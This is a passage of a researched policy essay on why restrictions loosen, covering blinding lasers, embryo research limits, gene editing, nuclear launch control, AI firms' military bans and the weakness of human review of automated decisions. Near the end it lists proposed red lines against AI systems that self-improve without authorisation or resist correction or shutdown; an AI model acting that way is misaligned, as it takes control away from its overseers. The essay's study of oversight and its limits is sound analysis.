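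The protocol has no inspectors and does not forbid developing or owning the weapons. Governments enforce it on themselves, mainly through military orders and legal reviews. More than 100 states have joined, including the United States, China and Russia, and none is known to have used such weapons widely.

There was some demand for blinding lasers. In 1995 a Chinese arms company was offering one, the ZM-87, for export, and the US Army was developing a rifle-mounted laser, which it cancelled that year. But soldiers close enough to blind an enemy can usually shoot him, and the prospect of veterans coming home blind appalled military officers as well as campaigners. The protocol banning blinding lasers also let armies keep the lasers they valued most. They may still use lasers to measure distance, guide bombs, disable sensors and dazzle people temporarily, even if someone is incidentally blinded.

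The ban on blinding laser weapons has held, but it covers only a small part of the harm lasers can do to eyes. Several countries are now deploying powerful lasers to shoot down drones, and stray light from them can damage eyes. In February 2023 the Philippines accused a Chinese coastguard ship of temporarily blinding a crew with a laser, which China denied. Neither use would break the protocol unless the laser was designed to blind people permanently.

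### Growing human embryos for 14 days

In 1984 a British committee led by the philosopher Mary Warnock recommended that scientists should not keep a human embryo alive in the laboratory for more than 14 days after fertilisation. Around then, a groove called the primitive streak appears, after which an embryo can normally no longer split into twins. The committee took this as the start of an individual's development. It also wanted a precise limit, because the public would not trust a vague one.

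The UK Parliament put the 14-day limit on embryo research into law in 1990. A licence cannot allow research on an embryo once the primitive streak has appeared or 14 days have passed, whichever comes first, not counting time in a freezer. The Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority licenses each project and inspects laboratories, and unlicensed work is a crime. At least a dozen countries adopted similar laws. Elsewhere, including the United States, the limit was mostly a professional norm, backed by journals, funders and the guidelines of the International Society for Stem Cell Research.

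For most of its history, the 14-day rule on embryo research forbade something nobody could do, because embryos in the laboratory died after about nine days at most. In 2016, teams in Cambridge and New York kept embryos alive for 12 or 13 days, then stopped the experiments because of the rule.

Calls to go further soon followed, because the body plan forms and many birth defects begin in the third and fourth weeks, which scientists can hardly observe in pregnancy. In 2021 the stem-cell society removed longer embryo culture from its list of prohibited research and suggested that countries consider it after public discussion. An advisory body to the Dutch government recommended a 28-day limit in 2023, and the British regulator did the same in November 2024, though only Parliament can change the British limit.

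Whether extending the limit on embryo research from 14 to 28 days would be erosion depends on what one takes to be the original reason for the limit. If the reason was that an individual begins at the primitive streak, the scientific usefulness of later research does not address it. Supporters of 28 days say that the ability to feel matters, and an embryo of that age has no working brain. That may be a good reason for a new limit, but 14 days was chosen for a different reason.

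Scientists can also work around the definition. Since 2023, several teams have used stem cells to build structures that resemble embryos about 14 days old. These structures are made without fertilising an egg, so the limit in British law does not cover them.

### Editing genes that children inherit

Heritable genome editing means changing the DNA of an egg, sperm or embryo and then starting a pregnancy, so that the change passes to later generations. It differs from treating a patient's own cells, which doctors may do with approval. The Council of Europe's 1997 Oviedo Convention bans it in countries that ratify the treaty. Françoise Baylis and colleagues found in 2020 that 75 countries prohibited it, five of them with possible exceptions, and that none explicitly allowed it.

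The American restriction is unusual. Since the end of 2015, Congress has barred the Food and Drug Administration from spending money to review applications for such trials, and a trial cannot lawfully begin without a review. The rule is part of a yearly spending law, so it lapses unless Congress renews it.

In November 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twins whose embryos he had edited to make them resistant to HIV. A third child from an edited embryo was born later. Chinese guidelines from 2003 prohibited the procedure but set no criminal penalty. In 2019 a court sentenced him to three years in prison for practising medicine illegally, and China then strengthened the restriction by making it a specific crime to implant edited embryos. A violation does not weaken a restriction if the authorities punish it and others do not repeat it.

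Medical demand for embryo editing has been weak because most couples at risk of passing on a genetic disease can instead have a clinic test several embryos and implant an unaffected one. Editing also sometimes changes the wrong stretch of DNA or only some of an embryo's cells.

Pressure to allow heritable editing may be growing. In 2025 the American company Preventive announced that it had raised about $30 million to study whether such editing could be made safe, and at least two other start-ups had similar plans. In May that year three international gene and cell therapy organisations called for a ten-year moratorium. A justified revision would have to address the reasons for the restriction. Better tools could address the concern about mistakes, but not the objection that parents should not choose their descendants' genes. Parents who want taller or cleverer children would also be a much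 larger market than those trying to avoid disease.

### Recombinant DNA: rules meant to loosen

In July 1974, after scientists had learned to join DNA from different species, a group led by the biochemist Paul Berg asked colleagues to postpone certain experiments, such as putting genes from tumour viruses into bacteria. The group feared that the bacteria might escape and infect people. In February 1975, about 140 scientists and others met at Asilomar in California and agreed that most of the work could resume under precautions matched to its estimated risk.

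The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) turned this into guidelines in June 1976. The guidelines set four levels of laboratory security, from ordinary good practice to sealed rooms. They also required riskier experiments to use weakened bacteria that could not survive outside the laboratory, and banned the most dangerous ones. NIH could withdraw funding from anyone who broke the rules, but the rules did not bind private companies.

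Malcolm Martin, Wallace Rowe and colleagues then tested the fear directly by putting the DNA of a virus that infects mice into bacteria and giving the bacteria to mice. The DNA was far less infectious in that form than the virus itself. Other researchers found that the standard laboratory strain of *E. coli* survived poorly in the human gut. NIH began relaxing the guidelines in 1979, and by the early 1980s most experiments were exempt or needed only light precautions.

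By the test for erosion, this is close to a model of justified revision. The scientists had said which risk worried them, and someone measured it before the main rules were loosened. The historian Susan Wright disputes part of this account, arguing that the evidence was weaker than its users claimed and that commercial interest and the threat of legislation hurried the change. The revision could still have been justified if she is right, and nearly five decades of routine use without the feared epidemic support the scientists' judgment.

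The method would not have worked for blinding lasers or the 14-day limit, because no experiment could show that blinding soldiers is acceptable or when an embryo begins to matter morally.

### Human control of nuclear launch

On 16 November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima and affirmed that people should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The United States, Britain and France had made similar promises in 2022. The presidents' statement is voluntary, does not define control, and includes no inspections or penalties. Biden left office two months later, but neither government is publicly known to have withdrawn the commitment.

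American law goes a little further. The defence act for 2025 makes it US policy that AI should not compromise the principle that people must take positive action to carry out a president's decision on using nuclear weapons. This policy is not a prohibition, but the Senate committee's defence bill of June 2026 would forbid using AI to decide on a launch.

Demand for a fully automatic launch has always been low, because no leader wants a machine to start a nuclear war by mistake or to take the decision away from them. Still, the Soviet Union built Perimeter, a system to order retaliation if an attack killed its leaders, though by most accounts it left the final step to officers in a bunker. In 2019 two American defence scholars, Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin, proposed considering an automated response because faster missiles leave a president less time to decide.

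The greater pressure is on the steps before the decision. Neither the 2024 statement nor the 2025 law prevents AI from interpreting radar and satellite data or recommending a response. A president might have ten minutes or less to act on a warning. If software reports an attack with high confidence and nobody has time to check, a human makes the decision in name only, as with the officers who had 20 seconds for each target. In 1983 the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov correctly judged a computer's warning of American missiles to be false, partly because it showed so few. An officer may find it harder to disagree with a system that has a much better record.

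### Good design or weak demand?

These examples also have a selection problem, because the blinding-laser ban and the embryo limit are famous for lasting. Other clear bans did not last. A 1936 agreement required submarines to get a merchant ship's crew to safety before sinking the ship, with narrow exceptions. Germany abandoned the rule early in the Second World War, and the United States ordered unrestricted submarine warfare in the Pacific within hours of the attack on Pearl Harbor. The rule was precise and legally binding, but a submarine that surfaced to follow it gave up its main advantage.

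The embryo limit comes closest to an experiment, because its wording stayed much the same while demand changed. It went almost unchallenged for the three decades when nobody could keep an embryo alive long enough to reach it. Within nine years of the first embryos to come close, a national regulator wanted to double it. This suggests that whether a restriction holds depends on demand. The OpenAI list suggests the same, since every item was on the same page and the company could change any of them equally easily. It mostly kept the bans on things that few legitimate customers want, such as malware, fraud and child abuse, and loosened those on medicine, law, finance and government. Political campaigning is an exception, because parties would pay for it and OpenAI still bans it.

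The design of the restrictions also helped them hold. The two teams in 2016 stopped their experiments on time because the limit was a number, which left no room for dispute, and British scientists who want more time have to persuade Parliament in public. The laser protocol banned only the weapon that armies could most easily do without, which kept demand for it low. But a ban that narrow leaves most related uses unrestricted.

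## What drove the relaxations?

A restriction is more likely to last when few people want the use it forbids, but demand doesn't fully explain why the people in charge loosened one. They may have learned that the use was safer than they had feared, or they may have given in to pressure from customers, rivals, a war or a new government.

| Case | Kind of restriction | Who could change it | Reason given | Had evidence answered it? | Immediate cause of the change | What replaced it |
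|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Driver rule in the Vienna treaty, 2022 | Law | The treaty's parties | Road safety, as a general aim | No | Eight governments proposed an amendment; some countries already allowed the cars | Each country's own rules |
| California's limits on driverless cars, 2018–2023 | Approval gate | State regulators | Companies must operate the cars safely | Partly: for Waymo's injury record, mostly afterwards | Companies applied to expand | Permits that regulators can suspend |
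| US directive on autonomous weapons, and Maven | Standard | The Pentagon | Preventing unintended attacks | Unknown | Demand for faster targeting, then war | A person approves the software's proposals |
| Israeli checks on targets, 2023 | Legal duty and army rules | Army commanders | Attacking only lawful targets | No, if the officers' accounts are right | Demand for more targets in Gaza | Approval in about 20 seconds, which the army disputes |
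| Military bans at OpenAI, Meta and Google, 2024–2025 | Voluntary commitment | Each company | Physical harm (OpenAI); no separate reason (Google) | No | Government work and rivalry between countries | Looser company rules, then "lawful use" contracts |
| Anthropic's two military limits, 2026 | Voluntary commitment | Anthropic | Unreliable models; outdated surveillance law | No | Anthropic kept them, so the Pentagon changed suppliers | Other companies' terms |
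| French ban on automated credit decisions, 2018 | Law | Parliament | Human identity and liberty | Partly | France matched its law to the GDPR | Exceptions, with human review on request |
| US disparate-impact rule in lending, 2025 | Law | The president and regulators | Neutral policies can exclude people without good reason | No | Change of government | Rules against intentional discrimination; some state enforcement |
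| FDA authorisation of eye screening, 2018 | Approval gate | FDA | Devices must be safe and effective | Yes | A trial met its targets | Testing requirements for later products |
| FDA review of software that advises doctors, 2026 | Approval gate | FDA | Doctors may defer to software | No | A drive to cut regulation | The doctor's own check |
| Utah's limits on prescribing, 2025–2026 | Licensing law | A state office and licensing agencies | Prescribers must be competent and answer for mistakes | Partly: competence is still under test | Company applications; a shortage of doctors | Review by doctors, reduced in stages |
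| Virginia's ban on police facial recognition, 2022 | Law | Legislature | Misidentification; lack of public control | Partly | Fear of crime; industry lobbying | Fourteen permitted uses and an accuracy test |
| New Orleans' ban on police facial recognition, 2022 | Law | City council | Bias; no comprehensive policy | Partly | A rise in killings | Review by examiners, then private alerts outside the rule |
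| Anthropic's general promise to pause, 2026 | Voluntary commitment | Anthropic | Models may outrun safety measures | No | Competition | Risk reports and narrower duties to delay |

Anthropic kept its two military limits. Of the thirteen restrictions that loosened, only the one on eye screening loosened after evidence had fully resolved the concern behind it. This proportion can't be generalized to all AI restrictions, since many of these cases are well known because the restrictions loosened.

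### Learning or pressure?

If officials and companies were learning from experience, we would expect them to have loosened restrictions after evidence of safety and tightened them after failures. If they were responding to pressure, we would expect the changes to have followed contracts, rivals' moves, wars and changes of government.

Eye screening fits the learning explanation best, because the trial had targets that the software could have missed. California fits it partly, because the state's motor vehicle department suspended Cruise's permits three weeks after the crash. But two months before the crash, a different state regulator had let Cruise expand without asking for a crash rate.

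The changes to the military bans are consistent with pressure. OpenAI, Meta and Google all dropped or narrowed their bans within thirteen months. None of them cited a finding that military AI had become safer, and they spoke publicly of national security work and keeping democracies ahead. President Trump ordered the retreat on disparate impact three months after taking office. Anthropic gave up its general promise to pause because it was unwilling to be bound by one when its rivals weren't.

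Failures often changed little. The Pentagon still expanded Maven after the mistaken strike on a girls' school during the Iran war, whatever part software played in the strike. Virginia and New Orleans loosened their bans on facial recognition two years after Detroit police wrongly arrested Robert Williams over a false match, though Virginia added an accuracy test.

Pressure doesn't fully explain the relaxations either. A rise in killings pushed the New Orleans council to act on facial recognition in 2022. By 2025 violent crime there was at historic lows, but the police still asked for live alerts, which they had by then been receiving for about two years. It seems that adopting a tool in an emergency can create demand for it that outlasts the emergency.

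Commercial pressure can also fund learning. The makers of eye-screening software and driverless cars wanted to sell their products, so they collected the evidence that regulators needed. It is therefore more useful to ask whether bad results would have stopped a change than whether there was commercial pressure behind it. Bad results would probably have stopped the change at the FDA in 2018, and they did stop Cruise. Utah's office can refuse to let a company advance, but its agreement with Doctronic sets no pass mark. When OpenAI deleted its military ban, it named no test that the change had to pass.

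Giving way to pressure can be reasonable. A city with 145 killings in six months has a good reason to try new tools. The killings are a reason to accept a risk of arresting the wrong person, but they don't reduce that risk.

### Four theories of how limits slip

In both explanations, someone decided to loosen a restriction. Sociologists, lawyers and political scientists have also studied limits that weaken gradually, sometimes without anyone intending it.

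The sociologist Diane Vaughan developed the idea of the normalisation of deviance from the loss of the space shuttle Challenger, which broke apart in January 1986 after a rubber seal failed in the cold. She found that engineers repeatedly saw damage to the seals, formally acknowledged the danger, reviewed the evidence, accepted the risk and launched again. Each time they compared the damage with what they had accepted before, so the limit went from cautious in 1977 to very risky by 1986. Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study* explains that the engineers' repairs seemed to work because the shuttle kept coming back.

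Vaughan at first took some of the NASA managers' actions for violations, but she told Times Higher Education that they turned out to be "completely consistent with NASA rules". Her theory therefore would not explain a case in which people knowingly lowered a standard for some other gain.

When the automated tests for Anthropic's AI research threshold stopped being informative, the company turned to a small staff survey and carried on, which resembles one turn of Vaughan's loop. But Anthropic published and explained its changes, while NASA's engineers did not realise how far their standard had moved. Normalisation may help explain why weaker evidence came to seem good enough, but it doesn't explain why Anthropic dropped its promise to pause, because that was a deliberate choice.

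Function creep is a change in a system's purpose. The Dutch legal scholar Bert-Jaap Koops defines it as an "imperceptibly transformative and therewith contestable change" in what a data-processing system properly does. The change has to be one of kind, beyond ordinary improvement, and has to happen so quietly that people miss the chance to argue about it. A new purpose does not count if it was announced and debated beforehand, or if the owners had planned it from the start.

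Project Maven meets the first half of Koops's definition, because labelling a truck in a video and proposing it as a target are different kinds of task. It is less clear that the change was imperceptible. Google's staff protested in 2018, when Maven was still labelling video, because they could see where it might lead, and officials later spoke openly about its part in air strikes. Koops's definition fits the gap in the rules better than the programme itself, because it went largely unnoticed that the weapons directive never required a new review as Maven's job changed.

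Volokh (2003), in *The Mechanisms of the Slippery Slope*, asks how one decision can make a later one more likely, even if supporters of the first would have opposed the second. Eugene Volokh, a law professor, describes several mechanisms, including these:

- Costs fall. A city that has already put cameras on its streets can add facial recognition cheaply.
- Enforcement needs grow. People who see a new rule widely ignored may ask for tougher powers to make it work.
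- Attitudes change. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Attitude-Altering Slippery Slopes* explains that people may infer from a law's existence that the justification for it is sound, and then accept other proposals that rest on it.
- Political power shifts. A decision about who may vote, for example, changes who wins the next argument.

A slippery slope in New Orleans would mean that the 2022 vote to allow searches after a crime led to the use of live alerts. Low cost clearly mattered, because Project NOLA already had the cameras and the app, but the council's vote had not paid for them. Attitudes did not shift much either, since the council put off a decision on live alerts in 2025. There is also some evidence that the police would have used live alerts without the vote, which would count most directly against a slippery slope. They had quietly obtained searches from other agencies before the 2020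 ban, and might well have accepted Lagarde's alerts even if the ban had stayed in place.

A rule's effect can also change while its text stays the same. *Drift and conversion*, by the political scientists Hacker, Pierson and Thelen (2015), describes two ways this happens. In drift, the world changes and nobody updates the rule. A minimum wage fixed in dollars, for example, buys less each year as prices rise. In conversion, people turn an existing rule to a new purpose by interpreting it differently. The EU's top court did this in the SCHUFA case when it interpreted the existing limit on automated decisions more strictly.

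California's 2012 definition of an autonomous vehicle looks like drift, because Tesla's software came to do most of the driving and still fell outside it. It would not be drift if legislators had foreseen such systems and meant to exempt them, or had since examined them and chosen to keep the definition. Hacker and his co-authors also see drift as political, because people who gain from an outdated rule often block attempts to update it. Tesla gained from this definition, but that alone doesn't show that anyone blocked a change.

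### When a person approves but doesn't check

In six of the fourteen cases, human approval or review replaced a stricter limit. Spatola (2026) observes in *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop* that keeping a human in the loop is becoming the default safeguard in American policy on government AI. The value of this safeguard depends on whether people notice when the software is wrong.

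Automation bias, the tendency to defer to a computer, leads people to act on bad advice or to overlook a problem because the system raised no alarm. *Cybernetic and Epistemic* (2026) summarises a cause that the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge pointed to in 1983: automation leaves people with monitoring, the part of the job they do worst.

Researchers can measure automation bias by recording someone's judgment before and after they see the system's advice. According to *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of pathologists' work with AI, the clearest sign is a switch from a right answer to the system's wrong one. Without the first judgment, researchers can't tell whether the software misled the person or the person would have been wrong anyway.

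Wrong suggestions from AI can greatly reduce radiologists' accuracy. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust. Twelve of the next forty were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the least experienced radiologists rated only 19.8 per cent of mammograms correctly, compared with 79.7 per cent when it was right. Very experienced radiologists fell from 82.3 to 45.5 per cent, so expertise gives only partial protection. The figures don't measure how often patients come to harm, because no real product was involved and few hospitals would keep software that was wrong three times in ten.

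Training doesn't remove the problem either. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial in Pakistan in the summer of 2025 with 44 doctors who had taken a 20-hour course on using AI critically. Each doctor had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases, far longer per case than many reviewers get, and could consult advice from ChatGPT. One group got the advice unaltered and scored 84.9 per cent. The other group got advice with errors planted in three of the six cases and scored 73.3 per cent. If the second group did as well as the first on the three cases with unaltered advice, it scored only about 62 per cent on the other three.

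Good AI advice also helps people, so it isn't enough to tell reviewers to distrust the AI. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* describes a simulated study of 223 health professionals in which correct AI advice made an accurate decision far more likely, while wrong advice pushed accuracy below the level people reached alone. People defer more to an answer when it is harder to check independently. Explanations from the AI don't reliably help and sometimes increase trust in a wrong answer.

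Effort matters too. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people checked labels suggested by AI. They corrected fewer errors when a correction took extra work, and people with a favourable view of AI also corrected fewer. Approving is nearly always easier for a reviewer than refusing, because a refusal usually requires a reason.

Soldiers may do better than these results suggest. In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) compared 236 cadets at the US military academy at West Point with 702 members of the public of similar age and education. Each person had at most ten seconds to decide whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile, then received advice from an AI system or a human analyst and could change their answer. After adjusting for differences such as age and knowledge of AI, the study estimated that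 cadets followed the AI 8.3 per cent of the time when it was wrong, compared with 18.2 per cent for the public.

The cadets had chosen a military career and received military training, so the experiment can't show which of the two made them more careful. The public survey also dates from 2022, while the cadets' dates from 2025. Horowitz ran the Pentagon's 2023 rewrite of the weapons directive. Still, the result is useful because it shows that a reviewer with only seconds to spare can resist bad advice. The cadets could do so because the picture contained everything they needed, whereas an officer checking whether a man belongs to Hamas needs information that isn't on the screen.

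In the Israeli case, Kahn and colleagues think that the reports of officers having only seconds to decide were probably wrong, and that the use of Lavender reflected the level of confidence its commanders had accepted. If they are right, the weak point was the standard the commanders accepted, and more careful reviewers would have changed little. *Stuck on Suggestions* finds the evidence on whether time pressure worsens automation bias inconclusive, so studies of time pressure don't settle the matter. The stronger objection to a 20-second review is that nobody can consult a second source in that time.

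People also make the opposite mistake and reject correct advice. In 1988 the American warship USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner. Kahn and colleagues write that its combat system had correctly identified the plane as civilian, but the crew overruled it. In their own experiment, both groups failed to switch to correct advice in about 45 per cent of trials, though some participants may just have been confident in their first answer.

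Human review reduces errors only if the mistakes that people catch outnumber the ones they add. Let e be the software's error rate, c the share of its errors that reviewers catch, and f the share of its correct answers that they wrongly overrule. Review helps when:

c × e > f × (1 − e)

Suppose the software handles 1,000 cases and gets 100 wrong. Reviewers correct half of those, which removes 50 errors, but wrongly overrule 5 per cent of the 900 correct answers, which adds 45. The total falls only to 95. If better software gets just 10 wrong, the same reviewers remove 5 errors and add about 50, so the total rises to about 55.

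Real reviewers would probably overrule good software less often. But they would also watch it less closely, since earlier research cited by Kahn and colleagues found more automation bias when a system was consistently accurate. Both effects make a safeguard whose only purpose is to catch errors harder to defend as the software improves. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), Anthropic's study of its own coding tool, found that 1,053 paid testers caught a planted dangerous command 13.6 per cent of the time, and about 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts. Anthropic then made an automated check the default in place of human approval.

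### Does oversight make bad systems respectable?

Ben Green argues in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021) that nominal oversight can be worse than none. He surveyed 41 policies that call for people to oversee algorithms, and found that they assume people can do this well, though people mostly can't. An agency worried about a flawed algorithm adds a human reviewer who can't reliably spot the flaws. The flaws remain, but the agency can now say that a person is in charge. That makes it easier to adopt a system that the agency might otherwise have had to fix or reject, and it gives everyone a person to blame when something goes wrong.

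Green's own experiments support the first part of the argument. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes a 2019 experiment in which Green and Chen asked people to make decisions about defendants awaiting trial, some with an algorithm's risk score and some without. The score did not make the decisions more accurate, and in some conditions it widened the racial gap.

The claim that human oversight makes flawed systems acceptable is harder to prove, because it depends on what an agency would have done without that oversight. The FDA's January 2026 change fits the claim well, since some software now skips review on the ground that a doctor can check its reasoning. Europe's limits on solely automated credit decisions raise a related problem by giving lenders a reason to add a person, whether or not that person does anything.

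Utah is a counterexample. Doctors there approve the software's prescriptions during the early stages partly to find out how often it is wrong. This kind of oversight can give the state evidence for refusing to go further, but it works only if the doctors look carefully and the state acts on what they find.

Some of Green's critics accept his evidence but think he gives up on human oversight too soon. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024) finds that the research is mixed, and argues that since so many laws require oversight, the useful task is to work out when it succeeds. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) offers one answer, which is that an overseer needs the power to change the outcome, enough knowledge of the situation, control over their own conduct, and the right intentions. An employee who clicks "refuse" on every loan application below a cut-off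 may know enough about the applicants but have no power to approve them. An officer with the power to change a decision may not be able to learn enough about the situation in 20 seconds.

In *Humans in the Loop*, Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023) argue that a person can do more than catch mistakes. Correction is one of nine kinds of role they list. A person can also take responsibility, treat someone with dignity, or slow a process down. On this view, the doctor whose name is on a Utah prescription serves a purpose even when she hasn't read it, because the patient knows whom to sue. France's lawmakers of 1978, who worried about identity and liberty, might have wanted a person to decide on a loan even if a computer did it better.

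This is a good reply to anyone who would judge oversight by error rates alone, but it doesn't justify the oversight in most of the cases in the table, where the authorities offered human approval as protection against mistakes. Crootof and her co-authors call that the "MABA-MABA trap", after an old engineering list of what "men are better at" and "machines are better at". Policymakers see a weakness in the algorithm, add a human to make up for it, and forget that the combination has weaknesses of its own. Green is therefore right about the usual practice, although the West Point result suggests the practice could be better.

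### How much can fourteen cases prove?

The cases aren't independent, so there are effectively fewer of them than there appear to be. The Trump administration was involved in four: the weapons directive, Anthropic's military limits, disparate impact and the FDA's 2026 change. Two rows involve Anthropic. OpenAI loosened its rules on medicine and military work in the same rewrite, so counting them separately would count one decision twice. Europe's rule on automated decisions developed from the French one, and France later changed its law to match Europe's.

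Ten cases that all point to pressure would be strong evidence if they were independent. If they came from only three independent decisions, the agreement would mean much less, since three coin tosses all land the same way one time in four. The table also depends on judgment, because somebody has to decide what would have answered a reason such as "human identity". Another reader could move several cases from "partly" to "no".

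OpenAI loosened its military ban without evidence that resolved the concern behind it. That single case is enough to refute the idea that restrictions loosen only once such evidence exists. Showing that pressure causes restrictions to loosen would require comparable cases where the pressure was absent, or where it was present and the restriction held.

The closest thing to a comparison of how companies respond to pressure comes from the last week of February 2026, when the Pentagon wanted both Anthropic and OpenAI to allow "all lawful" uses of their models. OpenAI agreed and Anthropic refused, although only Anthropic had received an ultimatum. Pressure alone therefore can't explain what a company decides. The Pentagon still got its terms because it had other suppliers to choose from.

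## What would make a restriction on frontier AI last?

A limit on frontier AI has to hold while several companies can cross it and each would profit from doing so. It also has to hold years later, when the people who agreed to it may have left or changed their minds.

### Why a clear line is easier to defend

Kaplow's argument about rules and standards is mainly about cost. Suppose a rule costs F more to write than a standard but saves d each time someone has to work out what it requires. Over n cases, the rule is better if n × d is greater than F. Drivers and police apply speed limits constantly, so a precise number is worth the extra cost of writing it.

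By this reasoning, frontier AI is poorly suited to rules. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) counts roughly five frontier companies, and each new model differs from the last. A regulator could judge so few models one at a time. The argument for bright lines therefore depends less on cost than on whether the people judging the models can resist pressure.

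In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), a study of how opponents can settle on limits without trusting each other, the economist Thomas Schelling explained why a clear line helps a restriction last. The main powers in Europe had poison gas during the Second World War but largely kept it off the battlefield. Schelling pointed out that both sides could recognise "no gas" as a limit without discussing it. "Some gas" would have raised questions about how much, where and against whom, and an army that had used a little would have had no obvious place to stop.

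Anthropic's threshold for AI research, a doubling of the pace of progress, is one value on a continuous scale. If the company raised it to 2.2 times, critics would struggle to explain why 2 was right and 2.2 was wrong, since both are estimates. A ban on letting AI order a nuclear launch is easier to defend, because anyone who wants an exception has to justify the first one.

The drawback of setting a restriction at the most obvious line is that the danger may not begin there. For AI research, that line would be a ban on all AI assistance, even software that autocompletes code.

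### Promises to one's future self

In *Rules Rather than Discretion* (1977), the economists Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott describe a government that doesn't want people to build houses on a flood plain. It announces that it will never pay for flood defences there, which is the best policy before anyone has built. But if people build anyway, protecting them becomes the better policy, and people build because they can foresee that the government will want to protect them.

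A company that promises to pause dangerous work has the same problem. The promise requires little sacrifice while the danger is years away, and it reassures staff and regulators. Once the danger arrives, a pause might cost billions, and managers who can rewrite the policy have a strong reason to do so, even if they made the promise sincerely.

The usual remedy is to give part of the decision to someone who won't face the same temptation at the same moment. A company could require an outside body's consent to loosen a restriction, agree in advance to a penalty for loosening it, or accept a long delay before any change takes effect. These measures also make mistakes harder to correct, so the company should state at the start what evidence would justify loosening the restriction.

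### Five suppliers, ten years

The numbers in the next two examples are invented. Suppose a government wants a model for a use that five suppliers consider off-limits. Each refuses with probability 0.8, and their decisions are independent. The chance that all five refuse is:

0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33

The government therefore finds a willing supplier two times out of three, even though each company is likely to refuse. For a 90 per cent chance that all five refuse, each would have to refuse about 98 per cent of the time.

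In practice the decisions aren't independent, because each refusal leaves more work for the companies that remain. If the work is worth $1 billion and all five accept, each might earn $200 million. If four refuse, the fifth could earn the whole billion. Suppose the probability of refusing therefore drops from 0.8 for the first company to 0.7, 0.6, 0.5 and 0.4 for the others. The chance that all five refuse falls to about 7 per cent. A government that punishes the first company to refuse, as the Pentagon did in its dispute with Anthropic, lowers that chance further.

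Companies can also push one another toward safer practices. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, describes asking new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices had attracted them. He writes that those companies then become much more interested in those practices. This may well work for practices that are easy to copy, but it is less likely to when copying means giving up a large contract.

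A law would make the five companies' decisions all depend on whether the law stays in force. If there is an 80 per cent chance that it does, and the companies obey it, there is an 80 per cent chance that all five refuse.

Laws can also change, however. Suppose a restriction has a 5 per cent chance of repeal each year. Its chance of surviving ten years is:

0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.60

Over twenty years the chance of survival falls to 36 per cent. If repeal needs two bodies to agree in the same year, and each independently has a 5 per cent chance of agreeing, the yearly risk is 0.05 × 0.05, or 0.25 per cent. The restriction then has about a 98 per cent chance of surviving ten years. The gain is much smaller if one election can change both bodies.

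The yearly risk is also unlikely to stay constant. Almost no one challenged the 14-day limit on embryo research until scientists could reach it. If the risk is 1 per cent a year for five years, while nobody can do the forbidden thing, and 20 per cent a year for the next five, the restriction has a 31 per cent chance of surviving all ten years. Surviving the first five would be little evidence that it will survive the next five. This matters for frontier AI because many proposed limits concern abilities that models don't have yet.

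### Four designs

| Design | What it must define | How people detect violations | What penalty it needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute ban | An act that anyone can recognise | Inspectors or whistleblowers find secret work before it succeeds | One that outweighs the reward for being first |
| Ban with stated conditions for release | The act, the evidence that would lift the ban, and who judges it | As above, plus tests that the company can't prepare its model to pass | One for acting before the conditions are met |
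| Approval gate with outside evaluators | Which models need approval, and the pass mark | Evaluators have access, staff and time, including for models used only inside the company | Refusal of approval, and punishment for going ahead without it |
| Limit held by several parties | The same limit for everyone | Each party can check the others | A cost for leaving that the leaver can't cancel |

An absolute ban is the simplest restriction to state. *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'* (Barrett, 2026) reports on legislation that would permanently ban artificial superintelligence and create a federal department to police the industry. But if a superintelligent system is as dangerous as supporters of the ban fear, detecting it after it is built would be too late. Enforcers would have to stop an earlier step, such as a large training run, and lawmakers would have to decide in advance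 which runs might lead to superintelligence.

A ban with stated conditions includes a test for whether a revision is justified. The early rules on recombinant DNA worked roughly this way, because scientists had named the danger and could measure it. If nobody knows how to show that an AI system is safe, the condition may be impossible to meet for years, and companies will press for an easier one.

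The strength of an approval requirement for new AI models depends on the capacity of its evaluators. The Institute for Security and Technology warns that such a requirement would be effective only if the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's AI testing body, had enough staff and tools to keep up with every frontier release.

Adding parties to a shared limit makes it last longer if all of them must consent before anyone loosens it. But if five companies hold a limit that any one of them can break, a sixth makes failure more likely. Proposals for "shared" limits on AI often describe this second, weaker arrangement.

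### What campaigners want to forbid

The *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, which more than 200 prominent people signed, asked governments in September 2025 to agree on international red lines with strong means of enforcement by the end of 2026. Less than a month before the deadline, they have no such agreement.

Some of the campaign's suggested lines would bar people from handing nuclear launch decisions to AI or using it to kill without meaningful human control, conduct mass surveillance, or help anyone build weapons of mass destruction. Others would bar certain kinds of systems, including those that copy or significantly improve themselves without authorisation and those that people can't shut down at once after losing control of them.

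The Athens Roundtable, a regular meeting on AI and the rule of law, has raised similar concerns. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) cites the Roundtable's 2025 report among its sources on three dangers: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, offensive hacking, and behaviour that resists correction or shutdown.

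Agreeing on a list of dangers is easier than agreeing on limits. The line on nuclear launch is nearly as clear as "no gas". But "significantly improve" and "meaningful human control" are standards that somebody would have to interpret in each case.

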